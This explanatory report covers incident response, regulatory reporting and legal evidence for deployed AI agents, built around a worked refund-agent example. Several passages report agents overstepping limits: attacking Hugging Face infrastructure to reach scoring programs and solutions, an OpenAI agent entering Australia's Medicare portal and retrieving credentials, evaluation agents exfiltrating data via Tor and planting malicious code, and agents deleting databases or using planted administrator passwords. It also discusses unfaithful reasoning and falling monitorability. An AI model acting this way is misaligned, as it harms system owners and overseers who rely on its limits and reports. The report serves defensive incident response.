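Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A retailer has little need for this text in routine checks, but investigators can use it to distinguish an agent that exceeded its task by mistake from one that acknowledged the limit before exceeding it. Both leave the same network records. In the July transcripts, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Many others also acknowledged that the attack was outside their task.

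Wijk and colleagues used this text to infer why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. They took the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had a model label the reasons that appeared in each. An agent could have several:

| Reason in the agent's text | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the test's scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts from a private dataset | 89 |
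| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main reason per agent, the model selected the scoring program for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels closely, and they note that the two reasons often overlap.

OpenAI instead describes the aim as finding or stealing solutions. Fortune (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's account, also wrote that the agents were looking for answers. The agents' behaviour partly supports Wijk and colleagues. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes that count as proof of success. Stolen answers would have added little, unless the agents also needed to convince the scoring program that they had obtained the codes properly.

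Much of the reasoning text is about a scoring program that would read the transcripts and reject improper solutions. OpenAI was not using such a program, so the agents could have submitted the codes and received full marks. Reasoning text can help explain an agent's action even when the beliefs expressed in it are false.

The model's written reasoning can also be wrong about the cause of the action. The model generates it in the same way as its other output, and it may leave out what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of them. The refund agent could similarly write that a photograph showed damage when an instruction hidden in the file caused its action.

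A reason may have influenced an agent's actions even if it doesn't appear in the agent's written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about hiding from people, as opposed to automated checks. This is some evidence that the agents weren't trying to hide from people, but the researchers caution that their searches could have missed stronger cases. Outsiders can check even less, because OpenAI allowed the researchers to publish only thirty excerpts of the original reasoning, and they had to paraphrase the rest.

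The value of this evidence also varies between models. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability, or how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. An investigator should therefore check claims in the reasoning against other records. For example, if the agent's reasoning refers to a photograph of broken headphones, the investigator should check that the support system has that photograph.

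## Containing, reporting and repairing an incident

An investigation can take weeks, and a faulty agent can do more damage every hour, so the retailer has to act before it knows the cause. The usual American guide is NIST's SP 800-61 Revision 3 (2025), *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. It sorts the work into the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify and protect for preparation, and detect, respond and recover for the incident itself. NIST left detailed procedures out of this edition because they change often and differ between technologies.

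Faults in an agent can be harder to find than the intruder or malicious program that responders look for in an ordinary break-in. The fault may be one sentence in the agent's instructions, a note in its memory or a document it read, while the software and network traffic look normal. Every copy of the agent has the same instructions, so one confirmed mistake usually means there are more.

Suppose engineers give the refund agent new instructions at 09:00 on 6 July. Under the returns policy, customers who change their minds pay a 15% restocking fee, and customers whose goods arrive broken pay nothing. The new instructions reverse the two rules. Complaints lead staff to the fault three days later, after about 1,000 refunds.

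### The steps and the choices

1. Confirm the fault. Staff compare a few disputed refunds with the processor's records and the returns policy. The agent makes about 14 refunds an hour, so half an hour of checking costs little. If the agent may be sending customers' data to strangers, staff should stop it first and check afterwards.
2. Stop the agent or narrow its access. A full stop is safest, but it leaves staff with about 480 requests a day. The retailer could instead send only complaints about broken or unwanted goods to staff. Restoring the old instructions is quick, but it helps only if the instructions caused the fault.
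3. Revoke credentials if someone else may have copied them, or if the agent has used one that nobody gave it. A faulty prompt alone doesn't require this. Staff need their own read access to the processor, or they will lose sight of the refunds too.
4. Preserve any evidence that would disappear when the agent stops.
5. Find every other action by the same version or under the same credential.
6. Notify the people affected, and any authority that the law names.
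7. Repair the damage.
8. Restart the agent once it meets conditions that someone wrote down beforehand.

### Stopping quickly without destroying evidence

Stopping an agent can erase the evidence investigators need most, because the text the model was working from, unsent tool calls and temporary files may exist only in the running machine's memory. Leaving the agent running while investigators copy this evidence allows it to do more harm.

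The retailer can often avoid the choice by suspending the machine and saving a copy of its memory and disk. A suspended agent can't issue refunds, and investigators can examine the copy later. Requests the application has already sent may still go through, so staff should check the payment processor again after suspending the machine.

If the machine can't be suspended, whether to keep it running while staff collect evidence depends on the harm. Ten more minutes would mean two or three more refunds, probably one of them with a wrong fee, which is acceptable to preserve the evidence. If the application is disclosing addresses, staff should cut the power and accept the loss of evidence. Cutting the power destroys much less evidence if the application sends its traces to another machine as it works.

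### Finding the affected refunds

Staff should start from the processor's list. Suppose it contains 1,012 refunds made under the agent's credential between the change and the stop. Of these, 985 have a trace with the new instructions. Another 15 used the old ones, because their conversations began before 09:00 on 6 July. The remaining 12 have no trace, so the faulty instructions produced between 985 and 997 refunds. The retailer should treat all 997 as affected until it knows more.

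If the retailer restores the old instructions without stopping the agent, some open conversations may continue under the faulty ones. Staff should therefore search by version as well as by time.

Next, a program recalculates each refund from the order, the customer's complaint and the policy, without using the agent's figure:

| Finding | Refunds | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right amount | 620 | None |
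| Broken goods, 15% too little | 240 | Pay the difference |
| Unwanted goods, 15% too much | 130 | Cancel and reissue if still possible; otherwise ask for the money or write it off |
| Reason for the refund unknown | 7 | Ask the customer |

This table leaves out about 430 requests from the same three days that didn't lead to a refund. Some of those customers may have heard about a 15% fee on their broken goods and given up. Staff should also check the agent's other actions, such as saving notes to its memory.

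### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

An effect is reversible if the retailer can restore the earlier state, for example by cancelling a refund before the processor sends it. It is compensable if a new action can make up for it but not undo it. If a customer received $68 instead of $80, the retailer can send her the other $12, but she still went without it for a few days. An effect is irreversible if neither is possible, as when the agent has shown one customer's address to another.

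The same tool can have effects of all three kinds. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a five-level scale for how far someone can undo an agent's action, with rules that consider the call's arguments. They rated 536 tools, and for 118 of the 481 they could compare, their draft rating differed from the one implied by the tool's own labels. Their ratings are uncertain, since a reviewer working with AI help approved 148 ratings, of which only 75 matched theirs.

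Their experiments with files and databases more firmly support a simpler point, that recovery depends on what someone saved beforehand and what has changed since. If the agent overwrote a customer's address, the retailer can restore the old one only if it kept a copy. If the customer has since moved and entered a third address, restoring the first would erase her current one.

Of the 130 overpayments, the retailer can reverse only the few that the processor hasn't yet sent. The rest are too high by an average of $12, based on an average price of $80, or about $1,500 in total. Recovering the money would take more than 20 hours at ten minutes per customer and annoy people over the retailer's own mistake, so writing it off is probably better.

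The 240 underpaid customers are owed about $2,900. Paying them requires a large batch of refunds, which can also go wrong. Someone should approve the list, and ordinary code should make the payments, with a stored idempotency key for each one. The nightly search for orders with more than one refund will flag all 240, so staff should group these alerts into one case and check it against the approved list.

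The message a customer needs depends on how the error affected her. The retailer should tell an underpaid customer that it wrongly deducted $12, that it has now sent the money, when to expect it, and that she doesn't have to do anything. It should send this message only after the processor has accepted the payment. For a customer who received too much, it can say in one sentence that she may keep the extra money. Customers who gave up after hearing about the fee need a correction and an invitation to apply again. The 620 customers who received the right refund don't need a message, which would only make them wonder what was wrong.

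### What decides the damage in a database

Agents that write to databases can do far more harm with one command than the refund agent can with one refund. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) asked whether the model, the guards around it or the database itself determines how much damage a mistake does.

In three real deletions, including Lemkin's at Replit, the data survived in a place the agent couldn't reach. In February 2026, a coding agent at DataTalks.Club deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. The data came back a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. In April, an agent at PocketOS found an overly powerful token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held both the database and its backups, but the hosting company had its own copies.

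For their experiments, Kaya and colleagues built the database of a fictional shop and marked every 50th row as protected. In one part, scripts made 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table, in four relational databases. No model was involved. The researchers then tried to recover the protected rows:

| Database | Mistakes with permanent loss, out of those that applied | The same with a minimum backup |
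| --- | --- | --- |
| MySQL and MariaDB (each) | 18 of 21 | None |
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | None |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | None |

The results in the last column are better than a retailer could expect, because nobody did any legitimate work between the backup and the mistake. They mainly confirm that the suppliers' backup instructions work. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the data did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created, so staff should check the list of accounts separately after a restore.

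In the other part, small open-weight models worked as agents in nine database systems. Their tasks contained hidden hazards, such as a request to free disk space when a backup copy was the easiest thing to delete. The main comparison had 432 trials per system, with default settings. On Cassandra, agents destroyed protected rows in 62 trials, but Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table, so the researchers recovered everything. On MySQL, the loss was permanent in 66 trials (15%).

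ClickHouse can also restore a deleted table, but by default only within eight minutes of the deletion. The researchers tried to restore theirs within seconds, but a retailer that finds the deletion in its nightly reconciliation would be too late.

The losses were less serious than the percentages suggest, since only a backup copy was lost in 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, often because the task told the agent to remove everything that wasn't on a list. When only original records are counted, permanent loss ranged from none on the Cassandra database to 11% on Valkey. The researchers had also switched off MySQL's change log while loading the data, which ruled out one way to recover it. Permanent loss varied about as much by model as by database, from 3.0% to 16.8%.

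Restricting the agents' permissions cut the number of Valkey trials that lost original records from 48 to none, because the agents could no longer wipe a whole database. On PostgreSQL the number stayed at 21, because the agents could still delete rows. When permissions on PostgreSQL or MySQL stopped an agent from emptying or deleting a table, the agent sometimes deleted rows instead. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted permissions, agents used an administrator's password that the researchers had planted. Narrowing a running agent's access therefore contains a fault only if the agent can't do the same damage with its remaining permissions or any credentials within reach.

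The agents' reports were a poor guide to the repair. In at least one in five damaging trials, the agent left no usable report, usually because it had run out of turns.

Most of the trials used models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so these loss rates are weak evidence about current commercial agents. Four of the seven preregistered hypotheses also failed. The findings about recovery are more likely to apply to commercial agents, since whether a snapshot exists doesn't depend on which model deleted the table.

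### Two response times

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes an incident of its own in its *Incident Report*. On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the agents' task, in 10 runs.

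Containment was quick but came late in the incident, because the unwanted activity had begun on 25 July. AISI admits that general security monitoring caught the activity and that there was no live monitoring of the evaluation. A maintainer of the software project had already rejected the malicious code.

More work remained after the machines were stopped. One agent had left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents had found and used them. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted. AISI found no resulting harm.

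Notification took much longer in the other case. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI had been using an internal model to research public spending on medicines. The government received its first notice on 10 September, 84 days later, in an email to a public mailbox.

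Documents tabled in the Australian parliament give the dates. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts the access at four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, which was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during the review of old runs that it began after the Hugging Face break-in.

| Interval | AISI test | Medicare portal |
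| --- | --- | --- |
| First unwanted action to discovery | Up to 3 days | Up to 54 days |
| Discovery to containment | Within an hour | About 34 days, when the agency took the portal offline |
| Discovery to first notice | Before AISI published its report; no date given | About 29 days |

AISI's hour and the 84 days measure different things, and AISI had the easier task because the agents were still running on its own machines. OpenAI was searching through billions of past runs, which may explain much of the delay before 12 August. The search doesn't explain the next 29 days, which OpenAI attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. By October OpenAI's position had changed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer,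 telling a parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

The notice was still inaccurate after a month of checking. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later statement, covered in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among what the model retrieved. An early notice should therefore separate what the sender has confirmed from what it is still checking, and give a date for the next update.

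Part of the delay was on the Australian side. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and took the portal offline on 15 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese also wanted to know why government systems had not detected the access themselves. The agency had previously been slow to report data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of 165 breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven years, including 117 that it reported 50 or more days after learning of them.

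A retailer can avoid some of this by keeping a list of whom to call at its processor, its model provider and its regulators, including a number for each that someone answers at night. If it emails a general address instead, it will have a record of sending the message but won't know whether anyone has read it.

### Legal deadlines

Several laws set deadlines for reporting incidents, and they differ in who must report and what starts the clock:

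| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation that decides how the data are used | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | 25 May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
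| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | Safety incident | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

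The reversed restocking fee would trigger none of these. If the agent had instead sent one EU customer's order to another, that would be a personal data breach, and the retailer would have to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If the risk to the customer was high, the retailer would also have to tell her. European regulators treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, so it can't postpone the deadline by investigating every detail first, but it can send the facts in stages.

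Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or credit scoring. An ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk. The dates in the table reflect a July 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk rules.

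To protect evidence, Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This shouldn't prevent anyone from switching off a dangerous system, but an engineer who rewrites the faulty instructions without keeping a copy could break the rule.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the largest general-purpose models but sets no specific number of days for reporting incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for first reports, including 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The European Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 since 2 August 2026.

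California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The definition covers injury or death after a loss of control or a theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Medicare access injured nobody and exposed mainly statistics, so it would probably not have qualified. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

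### Restarting the agent

The retailer should set the conditions for a restart before anyone is under pressure to clear the queue. For the refund agent, they could be:

- Engineers have corrected the instructions and can reproduce the fault with the old version but not with the new one.
- The fixed test set now contains broken and unwanted goods, with amounts that a person worked out from the policy.
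- Staff have deleted any notes in the agent's memory that repeat the reversed rule.
- The 240 extra payments match the processor's records.
- A named manager has approved the restart.

The memory check is easy to forget. If the agent noted on 7 July that "broken goods carry a 15% fee", it could apply the fee again even with correct instructions. The three days of wrong refunds should also stay out of any baseline for anomaly scores or drift, or the program may flag the corrected agent as abnormal.

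If engineers can't find the cause, the retailer can still restart the agent with a lower refund limit. Whether or not they find it, people should review the first 100 refunds after the restart before they go out. If all 100 are right, the retailer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. That rules out a fault like the reversed fee, which made more than a third of the refunds wrong. A fault that affects one refund in a hundred could still be present, and normal sampling has to find it.

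## Producing the record for regulators and courts

Regulators and courts may ask for the agent's records months after it is back at work, and they may want the same files for different reasons.

A regulator asks whether the retailer had a control, whether it operated, and who acted on what it found. The refund rules and the code that enforced them show that the $200 limit existed. To show that the limit operated, the retailer needs records of calls the code refused, or of regular tests such as the marked $240 refund without approval. Closed cases show who acted on the findings. A court deciding a single dispute asks whether the record is genuine, accurate and complete, and whether the rules of evidence allow the court to consider it.

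If a system issues 10,000 refunds, a regulator can learn little about the rest from a perfect record of one. A court deciding whether a particular customer received her money can't settle that with a monthly report on the controls, even a good one.

Some companies discover that they have no logs only when they need to produce them. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes clients who promised logs, then reported three days later that they couldn't find them or had never stored them. She expects regulators to ask whether a company's measures were appropriate to the risk, so a policy on an internal web page isn't enough. Wityak was discussing employees' unapproved use of AI tools, and her company sells help with such incidents, so her account doesn't show how common the problem is.

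### An evidence pack for one refund

Suppose that in September the customer with the broken headphones claims she never received her $180. The retailer needs these items to answer her:

| Item | What it helps to establish | Who can vouch for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order 58213 and the original payment | She paid $240, including $180 for the headphones | Sales staff; payment processor |
| Her message and photograph, with times | What she asked for and when | Support staff |
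| Returns policy and refund rules no. 7 | What the retailer owed her, and the limit that day | The manager who issued them |
| Agent version, model release and instructions no. 41 | Which agent handled the request | Engineers |
| Trace, including the attempt that timed out | What the agent read and what the application sent | Engineers |
| Approval record, or the rule that none was needed | Whether the refund needed a supervisor | The supervisor, if there was one |
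| Processor's refund record and bank reference | Whether the money left, and for which card | Payment processor |
| Ledger entry | How the retailer booked the refund | Finance staff |
| Reconciliation for 14 March | Whether the log and the processor agreed on this refund | The owner of the reconciliation |
| Known faults in the log that day | How far to trust the log | Engineers |
| Hash of the record and the last anchored value | Whether anyone has changed the record since | The auditor who holds the value |
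| Export note: who copied the files, when and how | Whether the pack matches the originals | The employee who made the copy |

The processor's record and the bank reference matter most here, because the trace shows only that the processor accepted the request. They may also resolve the dispute without a court, for example if her bank showed the refund by reducing the original charge and she overlooked it.

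A company will be most tempted to leave out the list of known faults. On 14 March, the agent's log was missing four refunds. Her refund was not one of them, but a judge who learns of the gap from the other side may stop trusting the rest of the pack.

### How long to keep the records

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks, to monitor the system after its sale and to follow its operation. Articles 19 and 26(6) set how long the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must keep them. US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, have had much stricter duties for decades under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC):

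| Rule | Who keeps the records | What they keep | Minimum period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider of a high-risk system | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealer | Ledgers and daily records of trades | Six years |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealer | Messages about its business | Three years |

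The EU duties start in December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The incident rules for high-risk systems start on the same dates. Older guides and the first version of Sharif's draft give August 2026. That version also describes Article 12(2) as requiring logs to follow recognised standards, but the Act as adopted only lists what the logs must make possible. Article 12 doesn't prescribe a format or mention protection against later changes, so a provider could meet it with a log that carries little weight in court.

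Under the SEC rule, a broker-dealer must either store electronic records so that nobody can overwrite or erase them, or keep a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion that lets it recreate the original. The audit trail must identify the individual who made a change, where applicable. If an agent changes a record, the firm should therefore log which agent made the change and who was responsible for that agent.

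The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US broker-dealers, warns in its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report, published in December 2025, that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended, and that their many steps can be hard to trace afterwards. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, how to monitor their access to systems, and where to involve a person. For generative AI more broadly, it mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was in use. These suggestions create no new legal duties, but a FINRA examiner could well ask a firm what it did about them.

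None of these rules is likely to cover an ordinary refund agent, so the retailer has to choose its own period. Six months would be too short for many disputes, since buyers in most US states have four years to sue over a sale of goods. But the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The retailer can resolve much of this conflict by setting different periods for different fields. It could keep amounts, times, approvals and policy versions for four years but delete most photographs and chat text after one year, unless a customer has complained. It would then hold less personal data, but it would have weaker evidence in a dispute that begins in the third year.

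### Withheld evidence in EU product liability cases

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes it risky for companies that sell software to withhold records they have. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

Suppose a company sells an agent that tidies files on home computers, and the agent deletes a family's photographs. The family can't see the agent's traces or instructions, so it would struggle to prove what went wrong. The directive deals with this in two steps:

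1. Under Article 9, the family presents enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take trade secrets into account. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may matter when the evidence is a trace of 4,000 steps.
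2. Under Article 10, if the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company can still try to prove the opposite.

The presumption covers only the defect. The family must still prove that it lost the photographs and that the defect caused the loss, though the directive makes causation easier to prove in some cases.

Deleting traces quickly could weaken a company's defense, even though Article 9 covers only evidence at the company's disposal. Article 10 also lets a court presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. A company without traces would find it hard to rebut either presumption. Claimants can generally bring claims up to ten years after the product went on the market, and national courts have yet to decide how to treat logs that a company deleted on schedule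 long before anyone complained.

The retailer's refunds mostly fall outside the directive, which covers injury, damage to property and loss of private data. A customer refunded $12 too little has lost only money and would have to sue under contract or consumer law.

### Getting the log admitted in a US court

A claim on behalf of thousands of customers might reach a US federal court, as might a criminal case against an employee, though a dispute over $180 rarely will. The retailer then has to show that its log is admissible under the Federal Rules of Evidence, which address authenticity and hearsay separately.

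#### Authenticity

The retailer must first offer enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what the retailer claims it is. It can do this under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the process or system that produced the log and showing that it gives accurate results. For example, an engineer could explain in court how the gateway writes an entry for each tool call.

Under amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence that took effect in December 2017, the retailer can often replace the engineer's testimony with a written certificate. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* gives the example of a security system's entry and exit records. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data from a device or file, which the certifier usually checks by comparing hashes. The retailer would use Rule 902(13) for the log and Rule 902(14)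 for the copy in the evidence pack. It must give the other side notice and a chance to object. JD Supra's *Strategic Implications of Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* points out that both certificates establish only authenticity.

A vague certificate can fail to authenticate a record. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examined federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026. In one case, a New York court refused to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages because the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. In another, a Mississippi court found that movement data from a UPS truck was not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. The retailer's certificate should therefore explain how the software creates entries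 and how often they match the processor's records.

The essay found only nineteen opinions that discussed Rule 901(b)(9), and the party offering the evidence relied on it in only two. Testimony from a witness with knowledge came up in thirteen. Written opinions leave out the many records that nobody challenges, but the sample suggests that the retailer should know in advance which employee could explain the log to a judge.

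#### Hearsay

Courts normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at about the time of the event. The company must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. The other side can still have the record excluded by showing that its source or the way it was made was untrustworthy.

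The parts of the evidence pack fare differently under these rules:

- Automatic entries, such as the time and amount of a tool call, are often not hearsay at all, because the rules define a statement as something a person asserts.
- A supervisor's approval is a person's statement, and it can qualify as a business record if supervisors routinely enter approvals in the system when they give them.
- The customer's complaint comes from someone outside the business, so the exception doesn't cover it. If she is the one suing, the retailer can still use her own words against her.
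- A timeline that investigators wrote after a lawsuit began is not a routine record. The retailer should offer the original logs along with it.

The agent's own explanation, such as "the photograph shows a broken hinge", is more difficult. It reads like testimony, but nobody can cross-examine the model. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, thinks hearsay law probably does not apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination. It sees the problem as reliability, as with expert witnesses.

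#### The stalled Rule 707

The committee therefore proposed a new Rule 707 and released it for public comment in August 2025. An expert who relies on AI already has to satisfy the reliability standards of Rule 702, but those standards don't clearly apply when an employee who only ran the system presents the same output. Rule 707 would apply them in that case too.

In the comments, groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union argued that prosecutors were already using AI output in this way. A few others saw no problem yet, and most thought the term "machine-generated evidence" was too broad. In May 2026, the committee recommended no action for now and revised its draft. The new version covers only "artificial intelligence", ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, and adds a duty to notify the other side.

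The new term may not be much clearer. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panelists at a meeting on 15 October 2026 had trouble distinguishing AI-generated evidence from the ordinary use of software. In early November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the project survives, the rule can't take effect before December 2029.

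The rule would affect the retailer less than its name suggests. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) explains that it would apply only to AI output that amounts to an expert opinion. It would not cover the processor's refund record. It would probably cover an LLM judge's estimate that 1.6% of refunds were wrong, and it might cover the agent's finding about the hinge. The retailer should have a person ready to defend such conclusions in any case, because a court can already ask why it should believe them.

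### When records are lost

Suppose a customer's lawyer writes to the retailer in April, and in June the software automatically deletes the traces. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in force since December 2015, limits how a federal court can respond to the loss. As Grimm (2015) summarises, the court must first find that the retailer should have preserved the data in anticipation of litigation, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that nobody can restore or replace the data. The duty to preserve comes from case law, not from the rule, and usually begins when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, which here means April at the latest.

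The retailer can replace the refund record if the processor still has it, but the record of what the agent told the customer may be permanently lost. If the loss harms her case, the court can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting her lawyer tell the jury about the deletion. The court can presume that the traces were unfavourable to the retailer, or decide the case against it outright, only if the retailer meant to deprive her of the evidence.

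Before 2015, negligence could be enough for such an adverse presumption in several federal appeals circuits, including the Second and the Ninth, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015). A careless retailer is therefore safer in a US federal court than it used to be. It may also be safer than a software company under the EU directive, where the presumption of a defect doesn't depend on intent. Rule 37(e) also doesn't punish a retailer for approval records it never created, but without them the retailer still can't prove that a supervisor approved anything.

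### The order to keep OpenAI's logs

A company's legal duty to preserve records can conflict with its promise to delete them. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, partly over what ChatGPT reproduces from their articles. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those it would delete at a user's request or to comply with privacy laws.

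OpenAI had told users it would remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. It objected that the order forced it to break this promise to people who had nothing to do with the case. The publishers feared that deleted chats might contain evidence they needed, and that nobody could check once the chats were gone. Both concerns were reasonable. A district judge upheld the order in June. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose contracts ruled out storage.

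OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties reached an agreement, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved. In a later dispute, the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

A retailer whose agent used OpenAI's ordinary developer service that summer may have promised in its privacy notice that suppliers would delete customers' messages within 30 days. A lawsuit between other companies made any such promise false. The notice should therefore say that the law may require longer storage. For European customers, the GDPR allows an organisation to refuse erasure when it needs the data for legal claims, but it is less clear that a foreign court's order is enough.

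The retailer can make its own holds much narrower if it plans for them. When the lawyer's letter arrives in April, staff should be able to suspend deletion only for that customer's orders, or only for refunds made under one version of the instructions. They should move the held records to separate storage that few people can read, and lift the hold when the case ends. If the software erases data by destroying encryption keys, the hold has to cover the keys too.

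### How false records convicted people in the Horizon case

A court may admit a log with a sound certificate and matching hashes although its entries were false from the start.

The worst known example of courts trusting such records comes from the British Post Office. From 1999, it equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system from the company that became Fujitsu Services. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should have. If subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, counted less, the Post Office demanded the difference. It also prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting, although often no money was missing.

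The faults could be ordinary. In 2015, Horizon recorded an £8,000 cash transfer four times after the screen appeared to freeze at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, creating a false discrepancy of £24,000. The refund agent's duplicate $60 payment also followed a missing reply, but in that case the processor had paid twice, and an outside record proved it. The extra transfers at Dalmellington existed only in Horizon, and anyone who compared Horizon's figures only with each other could have found them consistent.

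Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions, and many subpostmasters went to prison. In 2019, the High Court found that Horizon's faults could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu's staff could change those accounts remotely. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that, before that judgment, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop the subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by law in 2024.

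#### The presumption that computers work

English law made these convictions easier to obtain. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer was operating properly before a court could admit a document the computer had produced. Parliament repealed the section, and since then courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

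That is sensible for a wristwatch or a kitchen scale. But an accused subpostmaster had to find evidence of a fault in a system she couldn't inspect, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error reports. An employee would be in the same position if the retailer accused her based on the agent's log. If her name is in the log as the supervisor who approved a $310 refund, and she denies approving it, she would need to know which programs could write to the approval field and what faults the engineers had found in it.

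In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked the public whether to change the presumption. Its *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* raises two practical difficulties. Requiring proof that every device works could slow prosecutions, especially for fraud, which can involve thousands of digital documents. The law might also need to separate text messages and social media posts from evidence that software generates. The refund trace contains both kinds of evidence, since the customer wrote her complaint and the application generated the payment record.

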